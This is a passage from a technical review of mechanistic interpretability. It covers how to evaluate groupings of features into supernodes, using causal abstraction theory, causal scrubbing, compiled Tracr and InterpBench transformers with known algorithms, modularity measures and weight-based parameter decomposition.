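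*Approximate Causal Abstraction* also bounds the error when the approximation comes before the merging. If a high-level model summarises a replacement model exactly, and the replacement model is within α of the real network, the high-level model is within kα of the real network. The factor k depends on how the summary affects the replacement model's errors. If a transcoder overestimates two features by 1 each, their total is 2 too high, but if it overestimates one by 1 and underestimates the other by 1, the total is correct. Merging can therefore amplify the transcoder's error or cancel it, so adding separate error figures for the transcoder and the grouping does not give the error of a supernode diagram.

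### Descriptions that are accurate because they say little

A description can have a low error and still be useless because it has no content. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives an example with models of smoking and lung cancer. Reducing a detailed model to two variables, smoking and health, produced an inconsistency of about 0.385. Reducing it to one variable produced an inconsistency of zero, because a model with one variable doesn't describe any effect of one variable on another.

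They therefore measure information loss separately. They translate an intervention into the high-level model, compute the outcome there, translate that outcome back into the detailed variables, and compare it with the detailed model's own outcome. The loss appears in the translation back, because the high-level model doesn't distinguish between the detailed states it has merged, so the method spreads the probability evenly over them. For example, a supernode with a total of 3 would translate back into every combination of activations that adds up to 3.

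More recent theory covers what a lossy summary can still be used for. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) starts from the abstract invariance condition, which lets two detailed values share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. The two-feature group breaks this condition, as total cholesterol does. Most earlier definitions of causal abstraction don't apply to such summaries.

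Xia and Bareinboim treat the lost detail as chance. In their main example, two companies sell insurance. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plan 1 and 10% under plan 2, and an analyst merges both plans into "cheap". Of the cheap plans the first company sells, 80% are plan 1, so its cheap-plan customers' claims succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite mix, which gives 0.26. The effect of "cheap" is therefore well defined only for a given mix of plans.

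Merging also creates a new dependence. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan it sells. In the merged model, knowing that a plan is cheap is not enough to predict the claim, so the company has to influence the claim directly. The same could happen in a circuit if an earlier feature controls the proportions within a supernode. The merged graph then needs an arrow directly from that feature to the output, although the original graph may have no such edge. A researcher might mistake this arrow for a shortcut in the network.

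Xia and Bareinboim tested their method on images, not on language model circuits. For supernodes, the theory mainly suggests reporting a group's effects as a range, with the prompts that produced that range, instead of as a single arrow weight.

### Causal scrubbing

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues test an explanation of a model by replacing everything that should be irrelevant under that explanation with values from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before.

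To test the claim that the "Digital" group affects an acronym only through the letter D, a researcher would replace the group's activations with those from a prompt that has "Data" or "Delta" in the same place, since these words should be interchangeable if the claim is true. The researcher would also replace the activations of any parts of the model that the explanation leaves out with activations from random prompts, then repeat the process many times and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The usual score is the share of performance that remains, where 100% means no loss and 0% means that the model does no better than a random baseline. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes applications of this method to a small language model that continues repeated text and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

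The swap test for a supernode is a special case of scrubbing in which only the group's total matters. Full scrubbing also tests the label and the parts that pruning removed. A bad score does not show which simplification caused it, so a researcher would have to scrub one simplification at a time to find out. The score also depends on whether the researcher replaces whole nodes or single connections, a choice that changed the measured accuracy of some Pythia-1.4B circuits by 85 percentage points.

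Merging nodes makes it easier for an explanation to pass causal scrubbing, which replaces each node's value with its value from another prompt. When three nodes are separate, their replacements can come from different prompts and may be inconsistent with each other. Once the nodes are merged, all three replacements come from the same prompt, so they are consistent. An explanation that merged the whole network into one node would score 100% but explain nothing, so scrubbing scores are only comparable between explanations with a similar amount of detail.

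### Explaining fewer inputs more accurately

An algorithm that matches a network on 70% of swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried to make such results easier to interpret by asking which inputs the algorithm holds for.

An earlier version of this idea appears in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which linked pairs among 1,000 examples if swaps between them worked in both directions, then looked for the largest set in which every pair was linked. The algorithm holds exactly on that set. Pîslar and colleagues consider this approach too rigid because a single failed swap excludes an example from the set.

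Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for different intermediate results in each layer. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no single hypothesis fitted all inputs. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model can use the first number when it processes the second but can't yet use the third.

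Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different inputs follow different algorithms. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well swaps with other inputs work, then add inputs from the top while the average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The algorithm that covers the most inputs gets them, and the procedure repeats on the rest. Whatever remains goes to a trivial model that computes the answer in one step and is always right. The strength of the combined explanation is

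1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

Requiring perfect accuracy leaves more inputs unexplained than a lower threshold does. On a second task, judging true-or-false formulas such as "not (X and not Y)", single algorithms covered at most half of the 64 inputs with perfect accuracy. One combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs, even though some of them solve the formula quite differently. With only two possible answers, many swaps will match a wrong prediction by luck, so 80% accuracy is very weak evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

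The coverage figures probably also overstate how well the method works. The method chooses inputs by looking at the results of the swaps, and picking the best cases will raise the accuracy of almost any algorithm. It also produces a list of inputs rather than a rule for predicting which algorithm the network will use. A simple rule, such as one algorithm for small numbers and another for large ones, would be much better evidence that the network switches between them.

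### No such curve for supernodes yet

No study seems to have drawn a similar curve for supernodes by merging them step by step and measuring the loss after each merge. Birardi and Paulo came closest, with two groupings of the Dallas graph and a swap test on the finished groups. But their groupings kept different features, so the difference in scores came from pruning, not merging. Patel and colleagues varied the size of groups but measured only how recognisable the groups were.

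Mazur and colleagues recorded the size of 86 graphs of an image model after each stage of simplification, including one that merges nodes across positions. Most of the reduction at the merging stage came from combining error nodes and input nodes. Features were merged only where the same feature occurred at several positions, which is safer than putting different features under one label. After pruning, the median graph still had 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features.

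The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. It would start with every feature as its own node and repeatedly merge the two most similar nodes until one is left, measuring the prediction error on new prompts after each merge. Merging near-duplicates should barely increase the error. If the error then jumped when, for instance, the Dallas features were merged with the Texas features, the jump would show where grouping starts to hide a step of the computation.

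## What do transformers with known algorithms show about grouping methods?

Researchers can't check groups in GPT-2 small or Claude against the algorithms these models learned, because nobody knows exactly what those algorithms are. Even the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues published for GPT-2 small is a doubtful standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of one part of the model at a time with activations from another input. Some parts outside the published circuit affected the output more than some parts inside it. Replacing the activations of the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the output almost every time.

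Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network to run a known algorithm. They then know which variables the network computes and where, and can score a grouping by how well it matches them.

### A language for transformer programs

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Each RASP variable holds one value for every position in the text. Every program starts with two variables, the tokens and their position numbers. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together correspond to an attention head. "Select" determines which positions each position can draw on, and "aggregate" averages a variable over them.

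The following program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

    is_x = (tokens == "x")
    prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
    frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

On the text "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the selector prevs selects that position and all earlier ones, so the averages of is_x are 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such a program into the weights of a transformer. It represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and translates every operation into an MLP or attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers so that each variable is computed before any others that depend on it. Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others.

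For the fraction program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

| Layer | Variable it writes | "x" | "a" | "c" | "x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | | | | |
| MLP 1 | is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | | | | |

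The correct grouping is therefore easy to write down. MLP 1 belongs to is_x, the head in the second attention layer belongs to frac_prevs, and the other two layers belong to neither. A method could still wrongly merge is_x with the input dimension for the token "x", because both are 1 at the same positions. They are distinct in the program, which computes is_x from its input.

In a transformer that runs a known program for sorting a list of different numbers, an attention head and an MLP belong together because they jointly compute one count. For each number, they count how many others are smaller. This count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and the program then moves the number there. The head attends equally to a marker at the start of the text and each of the w smaller numbers. It copies a 1 from the marker and nothing from the numbers, so its output is 1/(1 + w), which the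 MLP converts to w. For example, in the list 30, 10, 20, two numbers are smaller than 30, so the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP converts this to 2.

The head and MLP form one group here because Tracr treats the count as a single operation. Writing the count out in simpler RASP operations would add more variables to the answer key. So even when the algorithm is known, a grouping is only correct for a particular level of detail.

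### Compiled weights are too clean

Most weights in a compiled transformer are zero, and each variable has its own coordinates in the residual stream. A researcher can therefore read the variables directly from the activations, which is impossible in an ordinary model. A grouping method might work only because of these properties, so Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

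Compiled models also leave out much of what language models do. RASP selectors either pick a position or ignore it, and the programs give definite answers instead of probabilities. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that Tracr assumes biases in the MLPs, absolute position numbers and no normalisation, none of which holds in many current models.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix W that squeezes the residual stream from D dimensions into a smaller number d, and froze all other weights. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through W. The training minimises

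(error in the output) + Σ_i ‖h_i − ĥ_i‖²,

where h_i is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥ_i is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term is meant to keep the computation the same.

The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept separate directions, the network dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", and the position numbers shared space. The compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed one seems to store the place as a single number. After this change, the compiler's notes on where each value is stored were no longer a reliable ground truth.

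Compression may not produce much superposition either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment that compressed a compiled model with 45 dimensions. As the number of dimensions fell, the number of effective features per dimension rose from about 0.3 to 1. Further compression made the model fail rather than represent more features than it had dimensions. Superposition works best when most features are inactive on most inputs, but the variables of a small algorithm are often all in use.

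### Strict interchange intervention training

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to behave like the compiled ones. They assigned each step of the program to a head or MLP, then used interchange interventions during training. After a swap, the network had to give the same output as the program after the matching swap.

This method, interchange intervention training, can miss parts of the network that respond to the input but cancel each other out. Suppose the target is 3x + 2 and the network adds three parts, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, with only A assigned to the algorithm. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping in A from a run with x = 2 gives 8, as it should. The network passes every such test on A because B and C cancel. But swapping in only B from the run with x = 2 changes the output to 5 + 2 − 1 = 6.

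Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes the loophole by also swapping the unassigned parts. With L for the network, H for the algorithm, b for the base input and s for the source input, the training minimises three errors:

- interchange: the difference between L and H after both take the value of an assigned variable V from s
- strictness: the difference between the correct output for b and the output of L after an unassigned part U takes its value from s
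- behaviour: the difference between the correct output for b and the output of L without any swap.

For the main models, the first and third errors each had a weight of 1, and the strictness error had a weight between 0.4 and 10. Training for later models swapped a random half of the unassigned parts at the same time, which discourages those parts from compensating for each other.

InterpBench has 86 of these networks. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models on Tracr programs until they passed all swaps in the validation data. Their weights look ordinary. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the network's weights and those of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version. (A value of 0 would mean identical distributions.)

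The answer key still has weaknesses. In the fraction network, swapping any one unassigned part changed the output at most 9% of the time. But when Gupta and colleagues set all the unassigned parts to their averages at once, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. Only 84% stayed within 0.25, which is itself a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. The training stops unassigned parts from carrying information about the input, but they can still add a constant that the network needs. Networks that sort inputs into categories did better on the same test, with accuracies of 63% to 100%.

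### How circuit discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare methods for finding a circuit's edges. They ran ACDC, which tests edges one by one; subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over nodes or edges; and edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients. A variant of EAP uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps.

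The score was the probability that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so guessing would get 0.5. ACDC did best overall. If we pick a random ACDC score and a random score from another method, ACDC's is higher with the following probability:

| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.74 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.56 |
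| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 |

The last two methods are close to ACDC, and the difference between ACDC and integrated gradients was not statistically significant. ACDC and node probing differed clearly on the networks with known circuits, but not in an earlier comparison that partly used circuits people had found by hand. However, training the SIIT networks to a perfect score left them with very small gradients, which may have put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in an ordinary model.

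We can learn little about grouping from these scores. In the networks built from Tracr programs, every step has exactly one head or MLP, so a method that finds the right nodes has nothing left to merge. The IOI network is an exception because each step occupies a whole layer, but simply grouping its components by layer would give the right answer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two known rules. They too tested whether a procedure can tell circuits apart, not whether it groups their parts correctly.

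### Naming the role of each part

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, came closer to testing the labels of a grouping. They traced each component of 84 InterpBench circuits back to the variable it implements. Their benchmark gives an AI agent a circuit and a few examples of the task. For each component, the agent makes observations, proposes a role, tests it with interventions, then chooses one of five tags and writes a description. It must also work out what the whole circuit does.

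The table shows the results, with 1 as the best possible score. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. The last column comes from a separate test on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model.

| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Description of components | Description of task | Llama components described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
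| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | not tested |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The tag counts are exactly consistent with attention heads having two of the tags and MLPs having the other three. If so, always guessing the most common tag for each component type would score 0.64.

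A correct account of the task is also weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit's parts. Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. The two agents described the task correctly equally often. But Claude Code made a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

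The Llama results show why a method that succeeds on known circuits still needs further testing. Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but on Llama it often misidentified signals that only correlate with the answer as causes of it. The Llama test was small, though, and people had to construct its reference answers by hand.

There was also little to group, since the 84 circuits have 163 components, an average of 1.94 each. The agent received these components separately and never had to decide which ones belong together.

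### Recovering the program

A stricter test is to recover the whole program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them into transformers, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of its translations produced the same outputs as the original, 26% with identical code and about 47% with different code.

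Some of these differences are harmless. In one example, the translation took the absolute value of a number where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. The number could never be negative, so both gave the same variable. An exact match is therefore too strict a test of whether a method found the right variables, and matching outputs is too lenient. Comparing the values of the intermediate variables would be fairer.

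*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) tests whether a score can pick out the correct pair of features for selected components in two compiled programs. The compiler supplies the correct pairs. Both programs detect an "a" followed directly by a "b", and they give identical outputs at all 98 positions of the 30 possible texts of up to four letters. The correct pairs scored better than 500 random pairs for each task. But in another control, all 500 random candidates tied with the correct pair at the components that produce the final output, so the score could not pick it out there.

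In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) study small transformers that learned their tasks by ordinary training. They first rewrite the network as an equivalent program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for each path through the layers. They then delete whatever has little effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "key equals query". They count the recovery as a success if the short program makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of inputs.

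For one network trained to find the most frequent letter in a text, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. For a smaller network trained on the same task, it reduced the program from 56 lines to three. The short program counts the letters and outputs the most frequent one. Unlike an attribution graph, it covers texts of different lengths.

The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle longer texts than those in its training data, and for 9 of 14 such formal languages (sets of strings defined by simple rules). It failed on the six tasks and languages where the networks could not handle longer texts. Huang and colleagues conclude that these networks probably don't contain a short program, but the result would be the same if the method had missed one. Because nobody wrote the programs in advance, the 90% criterion tests whether a program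 predicts the outputs, not whether it uses the network's own variables. Huang and colleagues found two quite different programs for copying texts in which no pair of neighbouring letters occurs more than once.

### Newer compilers and benchmarks

Test cases have become easier to produce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) names two newer languages for writing transformer programs, ALTA and PSL, and trains a pretrained language model to adopt an algorithm from a compiled model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes how to write exact circuits directly into pretrained weights without training. These two insertion methods could provide a more realistic test, because the model would also contain many circuits unrelated to the known one.

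*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that leading language models can write the weights of small game-playing networks. The units in these small networks act much like on/off switches, so it is unclear whether grouping methods that work on them would also work on trained networks.

### A test for supernodes

No published study seems to have run a supernode method on a compiled or SIIT network. Arora and colleagues and Patel and colleagues scored their groups without a known correct grouping to compare them with. Saulus and colleagues had one, but only for simulated systems, not transformers.

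A first experiment could use programs in which one MLP layer computes several variables at once. Tracr already merges blocks that can run in parallel, and the compilation process shows which neurons were built for which variable. ADAG would be the easiest method to test because it works on neurons. The networks are probably too small for a useful sparse dictionary, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them. A method that relies on written descriptions would also have little information to use when the text is "x a c x".

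The score should separate wrong mergers from wrong splits. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 carry one variable, neurons 3 and 4 carry another, and a method returns the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Two of the three pairs it put together are wrong, and it split one of the two pairs that belong together. Overall, it correctly placed three of the six possible pairs together or apart. But any split into groups of three and one would also get three pairs right in this example, so 50% is no better than chance. The test therefore needs to include random groups of the same sizes, along with a grouping by layer.

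The graph can also omit a variable. In the fraction program, an attention head computes frac_prevs, so a graph whose only internal nodes are MLP neurons or features has no node for it. At the last position of "x a c x", the graph would show is_x at the first and fourth positions, each with an edge of weight 1/4 directly to the output. The edges add up to the right answer, 1/2, but no grouping of the nodes could recover frac_prevs. The test would have to include the outputs of attention heads, or else count the missing variable as an error of the graph rather than of the grouping method.

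A harder test would use SIIT networks in which each variable occupies a subspace shared by several components. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks on subspaces but have not done so. It would also help to include pairs of networks whose programs have the same outputs but different variables. If a method produces the same groups for both networks in a pair, those groups reflect the task and not how each network performs it.

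Researchers could also use transformers with known algorithms to test which of the usual scores to trust. They could make many groupings of the same network, some nearly correct and some badly wrong, and measure each one's silhouette score, response to joint steering and accuracy under swaps. A score that ranks the groupings by how close they are to the correct one would be a better choice for language models, where the correct grouping isn't known.

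## Do networks contain modules of their own?

A compiled transformer has separate parts for separate variables because Tracr builds it that way, but ordinary training may not produce such parts. Supernodes can't show whether a trained network has them, because a person or a language model decides which features belong together. Researchers who study modularity therefore divide the network using only its weights or activations, then check whether the groups do anything recognisable.

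Researchers also have to decide what makes a set of parts a module. The parts might be strongly connected, active at the same time or doing the same job, and these criteria can produce different groupings. In the IOI circuit, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 do the same job, but they are in the same layer, so neither can feed into the other. The S-inhibition heads do a different job and feed directly into both. A method based on connection strength would group a name mover with an S-inhibition head, while Wang and colleagues put them in different classes.

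### Measuring a split by its connections

The usual connectivity measure treats neurons as points in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. The normalised cut of a division into groups is

Ncut = Σ_k cut(k) / vol(k),

where cut(k) is the total strength of the links from group k to other groups. To get vol(k), add up the strengths of all the links of each member. Links inside the group count twice, once for each end. A score of 0 means that no links cross between groups.

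Suppose neurons a and b in one layer feed neurons c and d in the next. The links a–c and b–d have strength 5, and the links a–d and b–c have strength 1.

| Groups | Strength between groups | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 2/12 + 2/12 ≈ 0.33 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 10 | 10/12 + 10/12 ≈ 1.67 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 12 | 12/12 + 12/12 = 2 |

Without the division by vol(k), the best split would often just separate one weakly connected neuron from everything else.

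Every network has some best split, so a low score means little without a comparison. One option is to shuffle the weights and score the best split again. If the shuffle gives both strong links to neuron a, the best split of the example scores 1.09, which is worse than the original. But two of the six ways to place the strong links allow a split as clean as the original, so a network this small can't provide much evidence.

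In 2021 researchers reported that trained networks usually split into modules more cleanly than networks with random initial weights, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, made MLPs much more modular.

### Ablating the clusters

A clean split shows only that the connections are uneven. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ablated clusters in image classifiers to test whether the clusters have separate functions. They divided each network into 16 or 32 clusters, split the clusters by layer, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

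The table gives some results for clusters based on weights. The first column is above 0.98 if more groups than expected rank near the top in importance. In the other two columns, a value of 1 means the average group has the same effect as a random one.

| Network and images | Unusually important groups | Average loss of accuracy | Average difference between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
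| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In all four networks, the clustering found more groups of high importance than expected by chance. In two of them, though, the average group mattered less than a random one, so the clustering also found many unimportant groups.

The last column shows a null result. If a group specialised in recognising dogs, ablating it should hurt accuracy on dogs more than on other classes. On average, ablating the clusters produced smaller differences between classes than ablating random groups did.

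Hod and colleagues also generated images that excite a whole group of neurons as strongly as possible. A strong response suggests that the neurons detect related things. In the ImageNet networks, the clusters responded about 10–20% more strongly on average than random groups. The neurons in a cluster seem to share visual features, even though the clusters don't correspond to the classes the network has to recognise.

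The researchers repeated all of this with clusters based on correlations between activations, and saw no clear overall difference from the weight-based clusters. The CIFAR-10 network looks like an exception, because its activation-based clusters responded about twice as strongly as random groups to their generated images, while its weight-based clusters had little or no advantage. Two methods that score equally well may still have found different clusters.

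Both methods ignore signs, since they use absolute weights and squared correlations. A cluster can therefore contain neurons that work against each other, which would make its total activation a poor high-level variable.

### Features that fire together

Researchers later looked for similar structure among the features of language models. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features fired within the same block of 256 tokens.

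Their best measure of how often two features fire together was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose two features each fire in 10 of 100 blocks. If they fire together in 8 blocks, phi is 0.78. If they fire together in only the one block expected by chance, phi is 0. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which the features agree, would give the unrelated pair 0.82, because both are silent most of the time.

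Li and colleagues clustered the features by phi, without using their vectors. Dividing the features into two groups separated those for code and mathematics from those for English text. Dividing them into three mainly split the English group into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The researchers call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

The lobes also occupy different regions of activation space. Li and colleagues clustered the features a second time by the directions of their vectors and measured how much the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. A classifier also predicted a feature's lobe from its vector far better than from random vectors.

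The agreement is certainly not due to chance, but a number of standard deviations doesn't measure how close it is, because with thousands of features even a weak relation would be highly significant. The result also holds only for sufficiently coarse groups. When Li and colleagues looked for finer structure, such as features arranged in parallelograms like man–woman and king–queen, they at first found mostly noise.

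A lobe is also very different from a step in a computation. Two features can fire in the same block of text because it is part of a Python program, even if one tracks brackets and the other recognises variable names. Li and colleagues did not group features by their causal effects, so the lobes are better evidence that the model organises features by topic than that it computes in modules.

### Attention heads that share directions

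*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares groups of attention heads based on their weights with classes based on their function. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head reads and writes through sets of only 64 directions. If one head writes to the directions that a later head uses for its queries, the earlier head can influence where the later one attends.

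The projection kernel measures this overlap:

PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i,

where the θ_i are the angles between the two sets of directions after aligning them as closely as possible. Two planes that meet at a right angle in ordinary space share one direction, so their PK is 1. For two heads in GPT-2 small, PK ranges from 0 to 64, and two random sets of directions would score about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3. An older measure, the composition score, also takes the sizes of the weights into account, so a few dominant directions can determine the result.

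Some of the strongest overlaps match the IOI circuit. S-inhibition head 8.10 writes to directions that name mover 9.6 and backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6 use for their queries. But the outputs of duplicate token or induction heads overlap only slightly with the keys of the S-inhibition heads, so the map misses some connections that Wang and colleagues found by path patching.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the measure on 36 heads with known classes, including some that they had labelled themselves. Ranking pairs of heads by how much the earlier head's output overlaps with what the later head reads found these 36 heads with an average precision of 0.395. Ranking by the composition score gave 0.265, hardly better than the 0.25 or so expected from a random ranking, since a quarter of all heads have a known class.

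A second test measured whether heads in the same class use similar directions. A pair from the same class had more overlap than a pair that didn't share a class about 81% of the time. But same-class pairs are rare, and the average precision was only 0.047, so a list of the most similar pairs would consist mostly of heads that don't share a class. The weights therefore contain some information about the classes, but not nearly enough to reconstruct them.

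The projection kernel also had the highest average precision on both tests in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, although its scores were lower there. It may not transfer directly to newer large models, because many of them share key and value weights between heads.

The map also shows that head 4.7, which is outside the IOI classes, overlaps strongly with many earlier and later heads, so it looks like a hub. It mostly attends to its own position, so it may only pass on the information already there. But the residual stream carries that information forward anyway, and Yamagiwa and colleagues have not worked out what the head adds.

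### Reusing circuits across tasks

If a language model has modules, different tasks should be able to use the same ones. *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a vocabulary of "modular circuits", small subgraphs whose descriptions don't depend on the task. Researchers could then interpret each circuit once rather than again for every behaviour. The paper sets five criteria for such a vocabulary and reports that the circuits its method finds perform well on several metrics. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) study reuse by comparing the circuits for simple operations that can combine into more complex ones.

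*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The study extracted circuits for 1,000 examples across six tasks, including IOI and addition, and measured their consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if different examples of a task use the same parts, and specific if those parts matter more for that task than for others.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent but not specific. Different tasks used largely the same MLP layers, and ablating the shared parts reduced accuracy more than ablating random parts of the same total size. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent. The study concludes that whole components are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism and neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. Groups of neurons might do better, but these results don't show that suitable groups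 exist.

This also makes overlap between circuits harder to interpret. Some of the overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits could come from heads needed for nearly every task, although the overlap in the 2026 study came mainly from MLP layers. Merullo and colleagues' intervention on the inhibition heads is better evidence of reuse because it tested how the shared heads interact.

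### Splitting the weights into parts

All these methods group parts that already exist, such as neurons, heads or features. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves into new parts, each of which the model needs on only a few inputs. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Part c multiplies u_c by how strongly the input x points in the direction v_c, then adds the result to the output. A gate determines whether the part is active on a given token.

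The same matrix can be split into parts in many ways, and the right split depends on the inputs as well as the weights. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers is the sum of one part that copies the first number and one that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part that handles the direction (1, 1) and a part that handles (1, −1). If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split uses one part at a time, while the second always uses both. The reverse is true if the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1).

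VPD, a method from April 2026, trains the parts so that removing any combination of unneeded ones leaves the final output unchanged. It worked on a four-layer model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that this training signal is too remote in larger models because it must pass back through all the later layers. The paper's method, ASPD, requires the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix. It also ties each part's gate to a sparse feature of the residual stream, so the part is active exactly when its feature is.

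Cao and colleagues tested one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
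| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

ASPD clearly did better than VPD, but a transcoder did about as well as ASPD in Qwen. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, in which the same weights determine both when a part is active and what it reads. The parts are therefore closely related to the features in attribution graphs.

A second experiment removed the parts that most affect a chosen feature. In Qwen, with ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when random parts were removed. With VPD, it was no more concentrated than for random parts. Even with ASPD, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% of the change in the others.

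For the IOI task, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They linked parts by how well the output direction of one matches the input direction of the next and how strongly the two are active together, much as TWERA does for features.

They found one part of duplicate token head 3.0 that responds to repeated names, and one part of head 5.5 that contributes to induction. Both feed parts of S-inhibition head 8.6 that respond more strongly to a name's second occurrence. Deleting one query part and one key part from head 8.6 largely removed its attention to the repeated name. Other parts of head 8.6 feed the queries of the name movers and negative name movers.

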